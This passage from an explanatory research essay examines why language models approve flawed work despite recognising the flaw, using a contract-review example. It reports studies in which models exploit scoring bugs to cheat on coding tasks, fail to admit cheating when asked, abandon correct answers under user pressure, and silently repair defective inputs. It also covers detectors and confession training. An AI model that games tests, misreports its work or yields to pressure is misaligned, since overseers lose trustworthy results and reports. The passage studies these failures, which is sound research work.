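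The models read the original text and a description of an eye, and could answer with a grade, "none" or "several". Rovai and Rovai used 13 eyes with no grade and 27 with more than one, and called it a silent repair when a model gave one of these eyes a single grade. One version of the prompt told the model to apply the text exactly as written, and another described the model as an experienced grader.

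| Model | Silent repairs, told to be literal (of 40) | Silent repairs, cast as a grader (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, no reasoning | 34 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reasoning | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoning | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 6 | 13 |

Reasoning cut Qwen's silent repairs from 34 to 12 under the literal instruction. It helped Haiku less, and under the literal instruction its improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Rovai and Rovai had registered the hypothesis that reasoning reduces repair under both instructions, and they call the result for Haiku inconclusive.

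Qwen's improvement with reasoning is consistent with an access failure, because a model that has written "no grade applies" can use that sentence when it answers. But reasoning may also have helped Qwen notice the gap. Nobody asked the models separately whether the text covered the eye, so a model that repaired the text without comment may have missed the flaw, or may have recognised it and fixed it.

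Most of the study's other registered hypotheses were about Qwen without reasoning, and they did not come out cleanly:

- Most uncovered eyes would get a single grade when the model acted as a grader. This held when the researchers counted individual eyes, but was inconclusive when they counted distinct defects in the texts.
- The literal instruction would make "none" more common for uncovered eyes, though still less common than correct answers on ordinary eyes. The number of "none" answers went from 0 to 1, so the first half was inconclusive.
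- The model would report fewer than 20% of the overlaps. It reported 5 and 4 of the 27, too close to 20% for so few items to settle it.
- Where a text had several reasonable readings, the model's answers would settle on one of them. This failed, and it failed for every Claude model too.

Evidence also suggests that access to a description of the flaw isn't enough to change the decision. In *CausalT5k*, the models described the trap in the same response in which they endorsed the claim. If the description came before the answer, it was available when they answered, so something other than lack of access must explain why they still endorsed the claim.

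### The model may judge the flaw minor

A lawyer can notice the Tokyo clause, conclude that nobody will ever litigate over termination, and sign. A model that approves for the same reason may be weighing the flaw properly but misjudging its legal importance. To test this, the researcher can ask a separate copy of the model to rate how serious the flaw is before the decision. A low rating would support this explanation if approvals then fell when a note explained the flaw's consequence.

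A model can also describe cheating as wrong and cheat anyway. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores on programming tasks. It also reports that the models showed they knew users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked, which counts against the idea that they saw nothing wrong with cheating. METR concluded that the models seemed misaligned with the user's goals.

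Newer models still cheat, but they less consistently describe it as wrong. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. When they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, which the institute says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

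Judging by their answers to questions, the 2025 models seem to have known that cheating was wrong and done it anyway, while the newer ones often seem to have judged their conduct acceptable. These answers may not show how the models decided, because a model can state a rule against cheating that played no part in its decision, or make up an excuse afterwards. A better test is to state the rule explicitly before the task and see whether the cheating stops.

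### Another aim may outweigh the flaw

The model may recognise the conflict, consider it serious, and still approve the contract because the client wants to sign today. Researchers can test for this cause by changing only the client's wishes and keeping the contract the same.

Geng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 304 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case was neutral and the other included pressure from a user who disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 96.7% correctly at first, but abandoned about three quarters of those correct answers under pressure and finished at 27.3%. GPT-5.2 abandoned only 12.7% of its correct answers and finished at 84.5%. Sonnet 4.5 also abandoned all of its roughly ten wrong answers, so it seems to have yielded to disagreement whether or not its answer was right.

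This is good evidence that a user's opinion can override a judgement the model had already made. It is less clear that the model was trying to please the user. A person who disagrees may know something the model doesn't, so changing an answer can be reasonable, and these models may have given the disagreement too much weight. A researcher could test this in contract review by comparing a client who says the agreement looks fine with one who says only that the signing is today, which gives no reason to think the contract is sound.

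The aim of finishing the task is harder to isolate, but *Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for something like it in a model's activations. The researchers built a direction for how badly a task is going, and pushed the activations away from it while the model had opportunities to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 97% to 39%. Pushing away from a direction for desperation lowered the rate to 64%, and away from a direction for the task being impossible, to 80%.

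The direction for a task going badly combines a mood resembling distress with information about the state of the task. Pushing the model away from the mood part alone brought cheating down to 33%, compared with 70% for the information part. If that carries over to document review, the model's decision could depend more on how the job has gone than on what it has recognised. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same contract twice, once after an easy review and once after a long series of failed searches and complaints. As with Frank's edits, though, pushing on a signal is weaker evidence than removing it. A model that cheats less also may not report that the task is broken.

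### Training may have tied verdicts to other cues

Developers reward models for answers that graders like, so a model can learn to approve documents because they look finished, or to give a definite verdict regardless of what it has found. The fabricated papers in *BadScientist* relied partly on looking polished, but the study did not isolate the effect of polish by comparing papers that differed only in that respect.

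A game gives a clearer example of a model acting out of habit despite its own correct reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 27B play 64 games of 50 turns each, choosing on every turn between buttons that give random rewards. A well-known strategy for this game values each button at its average reward so far plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, then presses the button with the highest value. An untried button can therefore have a higher value than one that has given good rewards. The researchers told the model to write out this strategy, calculate the values and act on them.

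The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it still mostly pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues report the share of these greedy choices as 58% in their analysis but 64% in their introduction, and the share of optimal choices as 21%. The model had already written the right answer when it chose, so lack of access to that answer is a poor explanation for the greedy choices.

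When one button appeared many times in the history, the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed it up to 96% of the time, even if the reward was poor. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the initial training, in which a model learns to continue text. The 27B model repeated the frequent button in only 14% of cases. Its greedy choices may also come from training, but the experiment doesn't show this, and these models are small by current standards.

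More direct evidence comes from changing the training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) started with two models that rarely cheated, one trained on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. Further training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The researchers then gave both models programming problems whose tests conflict with the task:

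| Further training | Cheating, assigned rules | Cheating, rules grounded in values |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating | 52% | 13% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on code | 0.5% | 6.4% |

Training can therefore make a model much more likely to choose an action that violates the task, and the effect depends on what the training rewards. But these results don't show how often the models recognised the conflict, so the models may have cheated more without changing how they weighed it.

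The oncology study found a similar shift between two versions of a commercial model. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for evidence in 155 items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 4. Cases where the model acted when it should have stopped rose from 56 to 158, and cases where it chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible rose from 48 to 173. The paper attributes the shift to tuning for decisiveness, which is a reasonable guess, but the two versions probably differ in many other ways.

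### The instructions may leave no place for an objection

A model that can answer only "approve" or "return" may approve a contract despite a recognised flaw because sending the whole contract back seems excessive. Yang and Wang's engineering problems showed how much the available options can affect the decision.

Rovai and Rovai's study suggests that giving a model a way to report a flaw often isn't enough to make it do so. Every model could answer "none" or "several", yet Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning repaired at least 37 of the 40 defective items, whether it was told to apply the text literally or cast as an experienced grader. For other models, the role mattered. Sonnet 5.5 made 11 silent repairs when told to apply the text literally and 23 when cast as an experienced grader. Opus 5.5's silent repairs rose from 6 to 13, all on eyes with more than one possible category, and it never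 graded an eye that had none.

One explanation is the role that the prompt gives the model. People expect an experienced grader to produce a grade, and a prompt that calls the model a senior contract lawyer may likewise encourage it to resolve the conflict over courts internally, using whichever clause a court would probably prefer, and approve the agreement on that basis. This may satisfy a client who asked for a judgement about the likely outcome, but it is a mistake if the client asked for a list of drafting errors.

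The oncology models had the opposite problem, because they could always ask for more information and often did so when they already had enough. If a contract review adds an "approve with changes" option, the model may therefore choose it for some agreements that it would rightly have approved outright. The researcher should check how many clean controls move to the new option along with the flawed agreements.

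### Giving the deciding model everything

A remedy can also test a suspected cause, provided that it removes that cause and changes little else. The simplest remedy for an access failure is to have one model read the whole document and make the decision. Most of the models in Fukui's study found far more contradictions that way. But if a model has the whole contract, describes the conflict just before deciding and still approves, a missing section can't explain the approval, and the researcher has to test the description itself with a note.

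Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B came closest to the standard strategy, almost matching it, in a version of the game where the model first tried every button once. They conclude that models choose well when they know enough about each option. But trying every button first also removes the choice the model had been getting wrong, whether to press an untried one, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had started to act on its calculations.

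The same mistake is possible in a contract experiment. If the fuller briefing ends with "the termination clause makes this agreement unsafe to sign", the model can repeat that conclusion without weighing anything. The briefing should give the facts and leave the conclusion to the model.

### Reinforcement learning on the decision

If training tied the verdict to the wrong cues, rewarding correct verdicts should help. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B Gemma models on the reasoning and choices that earned rewards in the button game. Both models improved, and the 2B model tried about 12% more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%.

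Their abstract says that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the 27B model, which they did not train. The smaller models explored more after training, but they may have calculated better, acted more often on what they had calculated, or learned that new buttons give rewards. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to compare one model's calculations and choices before and after training.

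For contracts, a developer could reward a model for returning flawed agreements and approving their clean partners. The developer should then test it on kinds of flaw left out of training, and measure recognition as well as approval. There are several possible outcomes:

- Recognition stays the same and flaws of every kind gain weight. The training has probably changed how the model uses what it recognises.
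- Recognition rises along with the weight. The model may simply be finding more flaws.
- Only the kinds of flaw used in training gain weight. The model has learned about those flaws and not a general way of weighing them.
- The model approves fewer flawed and clean agreements alike. It has become stricter, and the weight may not have changed at all.

The size of the reward matters too. In coding experiments, *hacktrace* (2026) reduced the model's reward in proportion to how strongly a detector suspected cheating. On problems whose visible tests no honest solution could pass, a cheating solution still received 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for one that failed, so cheating remained the best option despite the penalty. A reviewing model could likewise learn to approve flawed work if the reward for finishing a review exceeds the penalty for missing a flaw.

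Detectors can also penalise honest work. In one of the paper's settings, a detector based on the model's self-reports reduced the reward for honest solutions that passed the tests by an average of 0.6 units, while the paper's own detector, trained on behaviour, barely reduced it. With much heavier penalties, honest solutions made up 23.6% of the results under the self-report detector and 26.0% under the behaviour-trained one. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the self-report detector's large false alarms made the model do less honest work.

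### Training models to confess

Another remedy is to reward the model for honestly reporting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after its answer, listing its instructions and stating whether it followed each one. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

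In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those counts, but the labels were wrong, and it admitted in the confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. If it broke instructions in 80% of cases, that would mean it confessed to nearly 95% of its violations, but if it broke them in 10%, it confessed to only 56%. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

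The most relevant experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. During training, the model's answers got worse according to a stronger evaluator, while its confessions became more accurate. A model can therefore get better at describing its failures while failing more often. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers who developed the method, who compare it to an anonymous tip line where the culprit collects a reward for confessing and also keeps the reward for the original offence.

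A model might approve the licence agreement and then confess that it ignored the Tokyo clause. The confession would help the client if somebody read it. It would also show that the model can report the flaw when only honesty counts, but that this ability isn't enough to change the approval.

Related methods differ in how far they separate the report from the decision. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, and the model then tended to admit to hidden objectives as well. That training changes the same weights the model uses to do its work, so it could also change the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model answers so that it can't affect the answer. This is useful for an auditor who wants to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.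 But even if the adapter reported every flaw, the model might still give those flaws no weight in its decision.

An adapter can also make a model describe what it has learned instead of what it did in a particular case. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained seven hidden behaviours into models, such as giving harmful advice only on certain topics. They then used an adapter to make the models describe their own behaviour, and detected all seven. A developer who suspected that training had taught a reviewer to approve polished contracts might be able to confirm it with such an adapter. The developer would still need to vary the polish and count approvals, because models with these adapters sometimes report behaviours they don't have.

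### Blocking approval after a flag

A company can bypass the question by writing software that blocks approval whenever the model flags a serious flaw. The rule works regardless of why the model would have approved despite the flaw, so it can't show what that reason was, or that the model weighs flaws at all.

Suppose a model approves 90% of clean agreements and 90% of flawed ones, so the flaws have no weight. When asked for a list of serious flaws, it flags something in 60% of the flawed agreements and 25% of the clean ones. If flags and approvals are independent, the rule has this effect:

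| | Clean approved | Flawed approved | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Model with the blocking rule | 67.5% | 36% | −1.31 |

The combined system now gives the flaws substantial weight, but only because a software rule connects the flag to the approval. The model itself decides exactly as before. In Frank's terms, the company has built the routing from detection to refusal outside the model. If someone removes the rule, or uses the model for a task the rule doesn't cover, the weight returns to zero. The rule also treats every flag alike, so a voided liability cap has the same effect as a misnumbered schedule unless the model grades them reliably.

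The rule may stop working if developers keep training the model under it. A flag now prevents the model from completing a review, so rewarding completed reviews would teach it to flag less. A researcher using paired contracts would see this as a fall in recognition, but only by repeating the private questions after each round of training.

The main drawback is that models also reject sound claims, and they differ greatly in how often. Geng and colleagues tested this on a balanced set of 100 sound and flawed causal claims. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the flawed claims, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rejected all of them. The three models would have looked nearly equal on the flawed claims alone, but Haiku 3.5 rejected 60% of the sound claims, Sonnet 4.5 rejected 40%, and GPT-5.2 rejected 10%.

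The invented example uses the flag rates of Fukui's groups of Opus 4.7 with reasoning. If 100 of every 1,000 contracts were flawed, the rule would stop 60 of them and 225 sound contracts. Having a lawyer check all 285 at $500 each would cost $142,500, or about $2,400 for each flawed contract stopped. If only 10 in 1,000 were flawed, the rule would stop 6 of them and about 248 sound ones, and the cost would rise to about $21,000 for each flawed contract stopped. That might still be cheap compared with litigation in both Singapore and Tokyo, but it would be expensive for flaws that a client could fix with a phone call.
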